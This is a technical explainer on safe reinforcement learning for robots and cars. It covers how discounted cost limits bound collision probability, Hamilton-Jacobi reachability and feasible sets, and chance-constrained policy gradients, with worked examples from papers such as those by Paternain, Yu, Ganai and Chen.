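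(Paternain and colleagues make the same comparison but give the chance of reaching step $t$ as $\gamma^t(1-\gamma)$, which is the chance of stopping exactly at step $t$. The additional factor is the same for every policy and so doesn't affect which one is best. It would matter to someone converting a cost limit, who would be wrong by a factor of 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Their theorem on discounted limits doesn't use it.)

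A real robot doesn't stop at random, so the discounted cost underestimates how often it makes contact late in an episode. The underestimate is at most a factor of $\gamma^T$, because no step up to $T$ has a smaller weight than step $T$. Writing $J_c^\gamma$ for the expected discounted number of unsafe steps,

$$\Pr(\text{collision by step } T) \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Pr(U_t) \;\le\; \frac{J_c^\gamma(\pi)}{\gamma^T}.$$

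If the designer keeps the limit at 0.05 but adds a discount factor of 0.99, the upper bound on the chance of a collision during a 100-step trip rises from 5% to 13.5%. For trips of about 300 steps or more, the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

Paternain and colleagues compensate by lowering the limit in their theorem for processes that continue forever. If $J_c^\gamma$ is at most $\gamma^T\delta$, the robot stays safe up to step $T$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the delivery robot, the limit becomes 0.0185. The designer can choose any horizon $T$, but the theorem guarantees nothing after it, and the limit shrinks quickly as $T$ grows. For 1,000 steps it would be about 0.0000022, so the robot could be unsafe at its first step in only one of every 460,000 episodes.

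For many physical systems, a safety guarantee can only cover a finite horizon. Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, point out that if random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, a system may be certain to leave any bounded safe set eventually. Paternain and colleagues prove that their discounted problem has a solution if some policy is very likely to stay safe forever. No such policy would exist for that system, but the problem might still have a solution, because violations in the distant future have almost no weight.

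Mestres and colleagues analyse discounting in episodes of fixed length. Their cost includes an allowance of $\delta/(T+1)$ per step, which they discount along with the cost. For the delivery robot, this amounts to a limit of 0.032 on $J_c^\gamma$. They prove that the collision probability is then at most $\delta\,\kappa(\gamma)$, where

$$\kappa(\gamma) = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}.$$

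Without discounting, $\kappa$ is 1, so the original guarantee holds. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 100 steps, $\kappa$ is about 1.71. The table gives the resulting guarantee for $\delta = 5\%$.

| Discount factor | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.999 | 5.3% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| 0.99 | 8.6% | none | none |

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the guarantee no longer limits the chance of a collision after about 450 steps, or 45 seconds for the delivery robot. The limit depends roughly on the episode length multiplied by $1-\gamma$. That product is 1 both for 100 steps at 0.99 and for 1,000 steps at 0.999, so the limit is 8.6% in both cases.

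A robot can meet the limit and still collide as often as these figures allow. If it touches the crate on 8.6% of its 100-step trips, always in the last step, its discounted cost is 0.032, which is exactly the limit. In 1,000-step episodes with the same discount factor, the limit is 0.005, and a robot could scrape along the crate for the last 76 steps of every episode and still satisfy it.

A policy trained in this way won't necessarily exploit the loophole. If the reward has the same discount factor, a shortcut late in the episode also brings little reward, so training doesn't particularly favor late collisions. The danger is greater when the reward comes before the collision, as when a robot takes a corner quickly and hits something several seconds later. Mestres and colleagues say their guarantees are loose compared with the safety their robots achieved.

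They discounted the cost because this worked better in their experiments when combined with their smoothed version of the indicator. For designers who need the exact guarantee, they suggest dividing the allowance by $\kappa(\gamma)$. The limit on $J_c^\gamma$ then becomes $\gamma^T\delta$, as in the theorem of Paternain and colleagues, and is just as strict for long episodes.

Another option is to discount only the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (Geibel, 2001), an early version of the error-state approach, uses a discounted criterion for a state's value and an undiscounted one for its risk. The cost limit can then still be read as a probability. However, an algorithm can no longer subtract a weighted cost from the reward and treat the result as a single discounted reward, so it has to estimate the return and the risk separately. This extra estimation seems well worth doing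 for a robot that operates in episodes of known length.

### When the cost isn't an indicator

The union bound extends to other costs if they are never negative and every unsafe step costs at least some fixed amount $\hat c$. The expected total cost is then at least $\hat c$ times the expected number of unsafe steps, and so

$$\Pr(\text{collision}) \le \frac{J_c(\pi)}{\hat c}.$$

A designer can protect people more strictly than crates by assigning a higher cost to contact with people. If each step of contact costs 1 for a crate and 1,000 for a person, an expected-cost limit of 1 per trip ensures that the chance of touching a person is at most 1 in 1,000 per trip, but it gives no useful bound on the chance of touching a crate. The bound still holds if near misses also have a cost, but it becomes more conservative because they account for part of the expected cost.

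A graded cost can remove the guarantee. The depth formula for hazards in Safety-Gymnasium gives a cost of zero at the hazard's edge, so $\hat c$ is zero and no positive limit bounds the chance of entering. A robot could enter the edge of a hazard in every episode and incur almost no cost. Adding a fixed cost whenever the robot is inside the hazard would restore the bound.

Negative costs allow safe steps to offset unsafe ones. The smoothed cost of Mestres and colleagues is harmless in this respect, because the credits for a whole episode add up to at most $\delta$. Larger credits are a problem. Curi and colleagues examine it for processes that continue forever with discounted costs, and they ask when a low expected total from a given state $x$ ensures that $x$ itself is safe. They write $V(x)$ for this expected total and require that the costs have finite bounds and that every unsafe state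 costs at least $\hat c$. The state is then safe if

$$V(x) < \hat c + \gamma\, C_{\min},$$

where $C_{\min}$ is the lowest expected total from any state. An unsafe state costs at least $\hat c$ now, and what follows can reduce the total by no more than the last term.

In one experiment by Curi and colleagues, a simulated running robot has a speed limit of 2, and the cost is its average forward speed minus 2. Suppose the delivery robot's cost is its speed minus 2, it never drives slower than 1.5 and settles at that speed within one step, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Driving steadily at 1.5 costs −0.5 per step, for a discounted total of −50. If the robot starts at 2.4, which is over the speed limit, the total is $0.4 - 49.5 = -49.1$. Both totals satisfy a limit of 0. The threshold of Curi and colleagues is $0 + 0.99 \times (-50) = -49.5$, which the steady robot's total meets and the speeding robot's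 total exceeds.

This threshold concerns only the present state. With an indicator cost and $C_{\min} = 0$, it is 1, and a robot that has a 90% chance of touching the crate in the next step, for that step only, has a $V$ of 0.89 and passes. To cover the next $K$ steps, Curi and colleagues add a condition on how $V$ changes over time. In every safe state, the expected value of $V$ after the next step must be lower than its present value by an amount that grows with the distance from $C_{\min}$. In the course of a proof they rearrange the condition into a form that is easier to interpret:

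$$(1-\gamma)\,V(x) + \gamma\,\alpha\bigl(V(x) - C_{\min}\bigr) \le c(x).$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The term $(1-\gamma)V(x)$ is a weighted average of the present cost and all future costs. Unless $V$ is at its minimum, the present cost has to exceed this average by a margin, so future costs must be lower on average. A robot that is slowing down from 1.9 to 1.5 can meet the condition, but one that is speeding up towards 2.4 can't.

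An indicator cost, which suits the union bound best, therefore almost never meets this theorem's condition. Its present cost in a safe state is 0, so the condition holds only if all expected future costs are also 0, which means the policy has no chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from there. A suitable cost has to vary inside the safe set, for example by rising as the robot gets closer to the crate.

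If the condition holds, and the expected value of $V$ after the next step is at most $\xi$, where $\xi$ is less than the threshold, Curi and colleagues can bound the chance of leaving the safe set within $K$ steps. They divide the range of $V$ into levels, bound the probability of moving between levels in one step, and combine these probabilities over $K$ steps. A smaller $\xi$ leaves more room for disturbances and lowers the risk. The calculation requires the function $\alpha$, which a designer would have to establish for each robot and policy. In practice, they suggest tuning $\xi$ to trade safety against performance.

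## Why does a cost charged at contact come too late?

An indicator cost is 0 until the robot touches something, which may be a second or more after the last chance to avoid the contact. A strict cost limit can still bound the number of collisions, but the cost does not show when a collision becomes unavoidable.

Consider a car that drives towards a wall at 10 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 5 m/s each second. To stop from speed $v$ with deceleration $a$, a car needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$, which here is $100/10 = 10$ metres. If the car starts to brake as hard as it can 8 metres from the wall, it hits the wall at

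$$\sqrt{10^2 - 2 \times 5 \times 8} = \sqrt{20} \approx 4.5 \text{ m/s}.$$

At 8 metres the indicator cost is 0. With time steps of 0.1 seconds, it stays at 0 for eleven more steps and becomes 1 at the twelfth. Nothing the car does in those steps can prevent the crash. Braking at 10 metres could have prevented it, but the cost was 0 then too.

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma et al., 2022) calls such states *inevitably unsafe*. The car has not yet violated the constraint, but it will under every policy. A hand-set margin of 10 metres would penalize this car, but it would also penalize one moving at 1 m/s that needs only 10 centimetres to stop.

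### Which states can still be saved

Let $h(s)$ be a number that is positive if the state $s$ is unsafe and zero or negative if it is safe. Yu and colleagues define the *feasible set* of a policy as the states from which that policy keeps $h$ at or below zero for ever. The *largest feasible set* contains every state from which at least one policy can do so:

$$S_f^* = \{\, s : \text{some policy keeps } h(s_t) \le 0 \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \text{ when } s_0 = s \,\}.$$

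Control theorists call it the *viability kernel*. (It is a set of states, unlike the set of feasible policies in a CMDP.)

For the car, the largest feasible set consists of every combination of speed $v$ and distance to the wall in which the distance is at least $v^2/10$. The car needs 2.5 metres at 5 m/s, 10 metres at 10 m/s and 22.5 metres at 15 m/s. On a wet road that halves the braking force, it needs 20 metres at 10 m/s. A policy that only brakes at half force also needs 20 metres at 10 m/s on a dry road, so its feasible set is smaller than the largest one.

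Heading matters as well as speed. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses a standard test case called the Dubins car, which moves at a constant speed of 1 and can steer but not brake. The car has a minimum turning radius of 1 and must avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.8. Suppose it drives straight at the obstacle's centre from a distance $D$ and then turns as sharply as it can. The turning circle clears the obstacle if the two centres are at least 1.8 apart, which means $D^2 + 1 \ge 1.8^2$, or $D \ge 1.5$. A car half a unit from the obstacle's edge ($D = 1.3$) therefore can't avoid hitting it if it is heading straight for its centre, but can stay safe for ever if it is facing away.

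### How an expected cost carries a crash back in time

It would be wrong to conclude that an expected-cost constraint ignores all this. The *cost value function* $V_c^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted cost from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$, and it satisfies

$$V_c^\pi(s) = c(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V_c^\pi(s')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Suppose the car's contact with the wall lasts one step and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Under full braking, the state at 8 metres has a value of $0.99^{12} = 0.89$, while the state at 12 metres has a value of 0. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general statement: if costs are never negative, $V_c^\pi(s)$ is zero exactly when $\pi$ never causes a violation from $s$. An algorithm with the exact function would have every reason to brake at 10 metres.

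In practice a neural network has to learn the function from experience, and information about a crash is slow to reach the estimates for earlier states. If every estimate starts at 0 and the network learns by one-step updates, the first recorded crash changes only the estimate for the state just before contact. The estimate for the state at 8 metres changes after about a dozen rounds of updates. Methods that use the total cost of whole episodes update earlier states faster, but they still need crashes to learn from, and crashes become rarer as the policy improves. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with a reward that arrives only at the end of an episode, which can make learning slow or unstable.

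Discounting weakens the signal further. One well-known method used a discount factor of 0.7 for its safety estimates. With that factor, the crash that is already certain at 8 metres would have a value of only 0.014, which a small fitting error could hide.

Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, measured how well such estimates separate safe states from lost ones. They used two simple systems with known answers: a particle that must stay within a stretch of line, and a Dubins car that must reach a circle. They gave several learning rules the same randomly generated actions. The rule that sums a 0-or-1 failure signal did reasonably well for the particle but poorly for the car. A more cautious version did worse on both. A rule based on reachability, which the next part explains, was almost perfect on both.

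The comparison wasn't quite even, because the reachability rule received distances while the others received only failures. Chen, Francis and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that a car can measure its distance to an obstacle more easily than it can collect collisions. That is a fair practical point, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rule and how much from the extra information. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) provides some evidence for the rule. Its method uses only fail-or-not feedback, with a recursion designed for that feedback, and it outperformed a well-known alternative in preliminary tests on a simple problem.

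A CMDP limits the average of the cost value function over starting states, which causes a problem even when that function is exact. Suppose 2% of episodes start with the car 8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, too close to stop, and the rest start where it can still stop. If the first contact has an undiscounted cost of 1 and later contacts have none, a limit of 0.05 allows avoidable crashes in another 3% of episodes. No policy can meet a limit of 0.01, even though the car can avoid the wall in 98% of episodes. The right limit is 0.02, but to choose it the designer would have to know what fraction of starts make a crash unavoidable.

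A requirement to stay safe from every starting state can't be met, because from some states no policy can avoid a violation. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) gives this as a reason to treat those states separately. The agent pursues reward where it can stay safe and minimizes the worst violation elsewhere, so it needs to know which states it can stay safe from.

### Replacing the sum with a maximum

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is a method from control theory for finding the largest feasible set. It starts with a signed distance, $h$. For the car, $h$ is minus the distance to the wall, so $h = -8$ at 8 metres. Suppose for now that the wall is a painted line the car can cross, and let $h$ be positive beyond it.

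The next step is to follow the car into the future and keep only the worst value of $h$:

$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max_{t \ge 0}\, h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

The table shows the result when the car brakes fully from 10 m/s.

| Seconds of braking | Speed | $h$, starting at 8 m | $h$, starting at 12 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 m/s | −8 | −12 |
| 1 | 5 m/s | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| 2 | 0 m/s | 2 | −2 |
| Worst value | | 2 | −2 |

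From 8 metres, the worst value is 2 because the car stops 2 metres past the line. From 12 metres, it is −2 because the car stops 2 metres short. The sign shows whether the car stays safe from that state onward, and the size shows by what margin. Because the worst value is a maximum over all steps, no number of comfortable steps can offset a bad one.

A program doesn't need to simulate the whole future to compute this. The worst value from now on is either the present one or the worst value from the next step on, whichever is larger. If the car also chooses the best action at each step, then

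$$V_h^*(s) = \max\Bigl\{\, h(s),\; \min_{a} V_h^*(s') \Bigr\}.$$

The largest feasible set contains exactly the states in which $V_h^*$ is zero or negative. In continuous time, the recursion becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation.

The classical way to solve the equation is to divide the state space into a grid. With 40 points along each axis, a three-dimensional state needs 64,000 grid points, and a six-dimensional one needs about 4 billion. According to Chen, Francis and colleagues, this growth limits the grid method to four or five dimensions. Reinforcement learning can avoid the grid by training a neural network to learn $V_h$ from sampled steps, just as it learns a value function for reward.

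But the recursion has a flaw for this purpose. If the network's first guess is 100 in every state, and $h$ never exceeds 100, then the right-hand side is also 100 everywhere, and the network never learns anything. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, credit the usual remedy to a 2019 paper by Fisac and colleagues, who added a discount factor:

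$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\Bigl\{\, h(s),\; \min_{a} V(s') \Bigr\}.$$

Each round of updates now shrinks any error by at least the factor $\gamma$, so the estimates converge. Discounting also changes the answer slightly, because the present distance to the wall is now given some weight. For the car, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and steps of 0.1 seconds, the boundary of the safe set moves from 10 metres to 9.3. A car 9.5 metres away gets a value of about −0.2, which marks it as safe, although it will hit the wall at 2.2 m/s. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the boundary is at 9.93 metres. In their racing experiments, Chen, Francis and colleagues raised the discount factor from 0.85 to 1 during training, which removes the distortion by the end.

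El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, point out that earlier recursions either converged or preserved the exact meaning of the value, but not both. They discount each future value of $h$ before taking the extreme. The discount factor is positive, so it doesn't change the sign of $h$, and a state that leads to a violation still has a positive value. They prove that this recursion also converges. For the car at 9.5 metres, the peak of 0.5 comes 20 steps later and is discounted to about 0.4, which is still positive, so the state is correctly marked as lost.

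Wang and Zhang note that the values still shrink as the horizon grows. The same peak 200 steps later would count as 0.07, and a small error in the network could flip the sign. They therefore learn the set directly, without distances. They start with all the states that are safe now and repeatedly remove those from which no action leads back into the remaining set. After $k$ rounds, the remaining states are those from which the agent can stay safe for $k$ more steps. A network learns each round from yes-or-no labels, so a danger far ahead counts as much as a near one.

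### Reachability as a constraint

A policy that always minimizes $V_h$ would be as safe as possible but would do nothing useful, since a car is usually safest far from everything else. Yu and colleagues describe their 2022 method as the first to use reachability as a constraint in reinforcement learning. From every starting state in the largest feasible set, the policy maximizes reward subject to keeping $V_h^\pi$ at or below zero, which limits the peak of $h$. From other states, it only minimizes the worst violation.

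The largest feasible set is unknown in advance, so Yu and colleagues replace the single Lagrange multiplier with a network that assigns a multiplier to each state. In states where some policy can still avoid a violation, the multiplier settles at a moderate value. Where no policy can, the violation persists, so the multiplier climbs to a preset maximum and safety outweighs the reward.

In the first experiment, a particle with limited acceleration had to stay within bounds, and the learned set closely matched a numerical solution. In the second, a simulated quadrotor followed a circle that extended beyond its permitted altitude range of 0.5 to 1.5. Over five training runs, the method learned to follow the circle as far as the limits allowed, without violations. A method with an ordinary cost limit and one with a fixed penalty both tracked the circle more closely but broke the altitude limits.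 Another method used a *control barrier function*, a hand-designed formula for how quickly a system may approach danger. It caused no violations, but the quadrotor only flew back and forth horizontally.

Yu and colleagues also tested three Safety Gym tasks in which the robots had only sensor readings such as lidar. Their method had the fewest violations and comparable or better returns. However, it caused more violations early in training because the policy explored the edge of the feasible set instead of staying well inside it.

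Ganai and colleagues raised several objections the following year. If a change makes part of a trajectory safer but not its worst moment, $V_h$ stays the same in every state before that moment, so the learning signal there doesn't reflect the improvement. A policy can also add any number of smaller violations without changing the maximum. The recursion also assumes that an action always has the same result, but a real wheel sometimes slips.

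Another weakness is that a real wall stops the car at its surface, so crash data would never contain an overshoot of 2 metres. An impact at 10 m/s could therefore look almost the same as one at 4.5 m/s. The designer would have to include the impact speed in $h$ to create an incentive to brake when the car can no longer avoid the wall.

Ganai and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with a probability. Let $\phi^\pi(s)$ be the chance that policy $\pi$ ever reaches an unsafe state from $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is already unsafe, and otherwise the average of $\phi^\pi$ over the possible next states. This equals the expected cost when only the first contact has a cost of 1, so the maximum and the sum are equal in this case. Their algorithm, RESPO, estimates $\phi$ for the safest policy and uses it as a weight. Where $\phi$ is near 0, RESPO trains the policy to maximize reward while keeping the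 expected total cost from that state at zero. Where $\phi$ is near 1, it trains the policy only to reduce the expected total cost, which helps the policy return to safety with as little damage as possible.

RESPO therefore goes back to the sum, but with a separate requirement for each state. In six simulated tasks, it generally had the best balance of reward and cost. In one task, where a robot has to press the right buttons among moving obstacles, the 2022 method earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. Ganai and colleagues also trained a standard Lagrangian method with a cost limit of 0, which had few violations but a reward close to zero. This is probably to be expected when some violations are unavoidable, because a single multiplier keeps rising until the penalty outweighs the reward in every state.

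### Avoiding an obstacle on a slippery road

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied these ideas to a production car on a surface with about 30% of the grip of an ideal road. Stopping from 15 m/s there takes about 38 metres, so a driver who sees an obstacle late has to swerve, but swerving too hard makes the car spin. The paper's $h$ therefore combines the overlap between the car's outline and the obstacle's with a measure of how close the car is to losing stability.

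Jiang and colleagues used the discounted recursion to train a network to estimate $V_h$ from recordings of five professional drivers, who made more than 300 manoeuvres to avoid a stationary obstacle. Mirrored and shifted copies brought the data to about 4.4 million steps, and roughly 35% of the trajectories ended in a collision. As speed rises from 10 to 12 to 15 m/s, the region where the network predicts a violation grows, mostly along the direction of travel, although the obstacle's outline stays the same.

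They then turned the estimate into a cost for an ordinary CMDP:

$$c(s) = \min\Bigl\{1,\; \max\bigl\{0,\; V_h(s)/\epsilon \bigr\}\Bigr\}.$$

The cost is 0 inside the learned safe set, rises outside it, and reaches 1 when $V_h$ equals a chosen value $\epsilon$. It starts as soon as the car leaves the safe set, one step after the action that lost the last chance to avoid contact. A cost charged at contact may come dozens of steps after that action.

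The constraint still limits the expected discounted total cost to 1, with a discount factor of 0.99. Because the graded cost starts from zero, the constraint does not bound the chance of a collision.

Jiang and colleagues compared three versions in simulation, with ten runs each. One used $h$ in the cost instead of $V_h$, so the cost was zero until the car was already overlapping the obstacle or unstable. Another kept $V_h$ but used the standard multiplier update instead of the controller-style update that Stooke and colleagues proposed.

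| Version | Runs without a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cost from $V_h$, controller-style multiplier | 100% | 100% |
| Cost from $h$, controller-style multiplier | 100% | 70% |
| Cost from $V_h$, standard multiplier | 100% | 90% |

To reach the goal, the car had to pass the obstacle and get to a target beyond it without leaving the road or turning too far sideways. The early cost seems to have helped with this, although the difference is only three runs out of ten. None of the three versions had any collisions, so the runs don't show whether the early cost reduces them. All three also had a fixed penalty for collisions in the reward, which may be enough to teach the car to avoid a single obstacle that is always in the same place. Ten runs without a collision are also compatible with a true collision rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

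On the test track, Jiang and colleagues compared the full version with a conventional planner and controller at about 15 m/s, with electronic stability control switched off. Both cars avoided the obstacle, but the learned policy did so more smoothly. Its peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s, compared with 1.24 m/s for the conventional system, and its peak steering angle was about 5 degrees, compared with 11. Its worst value of $V_h$ was also better (−0.031 against −0.022), but that is weak evidence because the same learned function had guided its training. The separate measures of clearance and stability, which don't depend on the network, also favor the learned policy.

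### Errors, disturbances and other drivers

The largest feasible set is defined exactly, but a learned version of it is an estimate. Wang and Zhang compared three learned sets for the Dubins car with a numerical reference on 60,000 test states. FISOR, an earlier method, uses the discounted recursion with recorded data. FVI uses a recursion that keeps the exact meaning but requires the car's dynamics to be known.

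| Method | Overlap with the reference set | Lost states labelled safe | Safe states labelled lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% |
| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% |

"Lost" includes states that are already unsafe. FISOR errs only on the side of caution. Discounting alone would cause the opposite error, as it did for the car at 9.5 metres, so another part of the method must outweigh it, probably the way FISOR estimates the best action from recorded actions.

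The error rate is only 0.42%, but errors of this kind tend to lie close to the boundary, where a policy trained to maximize reward often operates. Wang and Zhang also tested their method on 17 robot and driving tasks, aiming for zero cost. It met the benchmark's limit of 10 in every task, but its average cost was still 0.3 to 0.4 per episode. No reference solution is available for the six-dimensional state that Jiang and colleagues used, so the corresponding error rates are unknown.

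The safe set also depends on possible disturbances. If the car's brakes may deliver anything between 4 and 5 m/s², the guaranteed stopping distance from 10 m/s rises to 12.5 metres, and the state at 12 metres is no longer safe. Rao and colleagues count a state as safe only if the controller can keep the system safe from there under every disturbance in a given range, so their recursion takes the worst disturbance as well as the best action. Their trained policies had close to zero violations in simulations with such disturbances. Jiang and colleagues define their set in the same way, but their training formula uses only the next states observed in the test drives, so the network can account only for disturbances that occurred during those drives.

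An error in the model can make a safety manoeuvre dangerous. Chen, Francis and colleagues computed a safe set for a simulated racing car from a simplified model without tyre slip, and had a safety controller take over near the set's boundary. At first, the car completed nearly 80% of a lap, compared with about 5% without the controller. The controller's supposedly optimal response was to brake fully while steering towards the middle of the track, but as the learning policy began to drive faster, this made the car lose grip and spin.

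Moving obstacles and traffic are harder to handle, and Jiang and colleagues leave them to future work. When obstacles move, their positions and speeds become part of the state, and the safe set depends on what the designer assumes they will do. Suppose the car follows another at 10 m/s. If both cars have the same brakes and react at the same instant, almost any gap is enough. If the car in front might hit something and stop instantly, the gap has to be at least 10 metres. If a child might step out from behind a van 5 metres ahead, the car has to slow to 7 m/s.

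If a designer assumes the worst possible behavior from other drivers, a car on a two-lane road has no safe state to drive in, because an oncoming car could swerve across the line at any moment and, at normal speeds, no action would prevent the crash. The designer has to assume something milder, for instance that oncoming drivers keep to their lane, and the car's safe set is valid only while they do.

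## Can the chance of a collision be constrained directly?

A designer who will accept a collision on at most 5% of trips could use that limit as the constraint, which is called a chance constraint. It needs no tightened limit on unsafe steps, and it counts a long scrape and a brief touch equally. But most reinforcement learning algorithms can't use it in this form because they need a cost that adds up step by step.

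### A product instead of a sum

Let $\mathbb{1}_t$ be 1 if the robot is in a safe state at step $t$, and 0 if it isn't. An episode is free of collisions only if this number is 1 at every step, so the way to combine the numbers is to multiply them:

$$G = \prod_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{1}_t, \qquad\qquad \Pr(\text{no collision}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G].$$

Standard algorithms rely on the total cost being a sum. The total from now on equals the present cost plus the total from the next step on, so a network can learn a cost value function from single steps. A program can also subtract a weighted cost from the reward at each step. Neither method works with a product of safe-or-unsafe indicators, because the effect of one step depends on all the others. If the robot touched the crate at step 10, the product $G$ is already 0, and its actions at step 60 can't change that.

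The chance of a collision can be written as an expected sum of costs if the cost is one at the first contact and zero at every other step. The state must then record whether contact has already happened. The algorithm in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* uses such a cost and gradually increases the weight on the return until the risk exceeds the user's threshold. However, the cost is nonzero on at most one step per episode, so the agent gets very little information from each episode.

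### The gradient of a probability

Many algorithms improve a policy by following a gradient. The policy depends on a list of parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ of a quantity is how fast that quantity changes as each parameter increases. In *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) gave what they describe as the first explicit formula for the gradient of the probability of staying safe. They prove it by working through the episode step by step. Mestres and colleagues give a shorter derivation, using an identity published in 1990 that applies to any bounded function of a whole episode.

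The probability that a policy produces a particular episode $\tau$ is

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \mu(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $\mu$ gives the probabilities of the starting states and $P$ the transition probabilities. The probability of no collision is the sum of $p_\theta(\tau)\,G(\tau)$ over all possible episodes. Only $p_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, and its gradient equals $p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, in which only the policy terms contain $\theta$, so the unknown transition probabilities drop out:

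$$\nabla_\theta \Pr(\text{no collision}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, G \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right].$$

An algorithm can therefore estimate the gradient just by running the policy. After each episode, it adds up the terms for the actions taken and multiplies the sum by $G$. Chen and colleagues later named this estimator SPG-REINFORCE, after a classic policy-gradient algorithm.

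Suppose the delivery robot makes a single choice at a corner. With probability $p$ it turns wide, which is always safe, and otherwise it turns tightly and hits the crate half the time. The probability of no collision is $p + (1-p)/2$, so its derivative with respect to $p$ is 0.5. At $p = 0.5$, the derivative of the log-probability is 2 for a wide turn and −2 for a tight one. The estimate is therefore 2 on the half of trips with a wide turn, −2 on the quarter with a safe tight turn, and 0 on the quarter with a collision. Its average is 0.5, which matches the true derivative.

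The collisions contribute nothing to this average. Training makes tight turns rarer only because fewer of them end without a collision. Chen and colleagues say the main weakness of their estimator is that it is zero for every unsafe episode. Consider an early policy that scrapes along the crate on every trip, sometimes for 15 steps and sometimes for 25. With a count of unsafe steps, the algorithm can favor the shorter scrapes. But $G$ is 0 for all of these trips, so the estimator provides no information about how to make the policy safer.

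### A version with less noise

In a follow-up paper, Chen and colleagues replace part of $G$ with a prediction:

$$\nabla_\theta \Pr(\text{no collision}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} F_t\; \psi_t(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

$F_t$ is 1 if the robot has been safe through step $t$, and 0 otherwise. $\psi_t(s_t,a_t)$ is the probability that it stays safe for the rest of the episode after taking action $a_t$. If the robot hits the crate at step 60, its actions before that step still count, each weighted by its value of $\psi_t$. This version is called SPG-Actor-Critic because a learned estimate of $\psi_t$ (the critic) guides the policy (the actor).

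The formula is closely related to assigning a cost to the first contact only. Before any contact, the expected future cost in that scheme is $1-\psi_t$, so the two gradients differ only by a *baseline*, a number subtracted from the factor in front of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average unchanged as long as the baseline depends only on what happened before the action. The formula of Mestres and colleagues allows for a baseline, and a good one can help more than the critic does. The table compares the estimates for the corner, with a baseline of 0.75, the overall probability of no collision.

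| Outcome | Share of trips | $G$ alone | With critic | $G$ minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide turn | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Tight turn, no contact | 1/4 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Tight turn, contact | 1/4 | 0 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance | | 2.75 | 2.25 | 0.5 |

With the baseline, a collision has the largest effect of any outcome. But a baseline can't help when every trip ends in a collision, because $G$ then contains no information about which actions were better.

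The proof that the critic lowers the variance leaves out the terms $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, so Chen and colleagues present the claim for the full estimator as an intuition. In practice they also have to learn $\psi_t$, and errors in the learned $\psi_t$ bias the gradient.

### Navigation, landing and Safety Gym

The first tests used a point that moves among five round obstacles for 20 steps. With a fixed weight on safety, the estimator of Chen and colleagues produced a policy that reached the goal safely after 40,000 training episodes. Other weights needed up to 2,000,000 episodes, which is a lot for such a simple task.

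The follow-up paper treated the weight as a Lagrange multiplier and adjusted it towards a target of 95% safe episodes. Over five runs of 250,000 episodes, both estimators settled near 95%, and the actor-critic version did so faster and with less variation. Its critic was a two-parameter curve that depended only on the distance to the nearest obstacle. That is enough for a point that can change its velocity instantly, but not for a car that needs ten metres to stop. The multipliers settled at about 20 without the critic and 10 with it. Two exact estimators for the same problem should lead to similar multipliers, so the simple critic probably biased the gradient.

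Chen and colleagues then trained policies with many fixed weights, some on the probability of a safe episode and others on the share of safe steps. They plotted each policy's return against its measured share of safe episodes. At the same level of safety, the policies trained on the probability generally had higher returns. This comparison is good evidence for the direct approach because it doesn't depend on the choice of cost limit.

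Their best-known result comes from Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land softly on a pad. An unconstrained policy solves the task but often flies fast, so they required the spacecraft's speed to stay below 0.9 throughout episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They trained ten policies with each method and tested each policy on 200 episodes.

| Training method | Episodes entirely under the speed cap |
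|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Cumulative constraint | 89.0% |
| Chance constraint, SPG-REINFORCE | 93.3% |
| Chance constraint, SPG-Actor-Critic | 95.3% |

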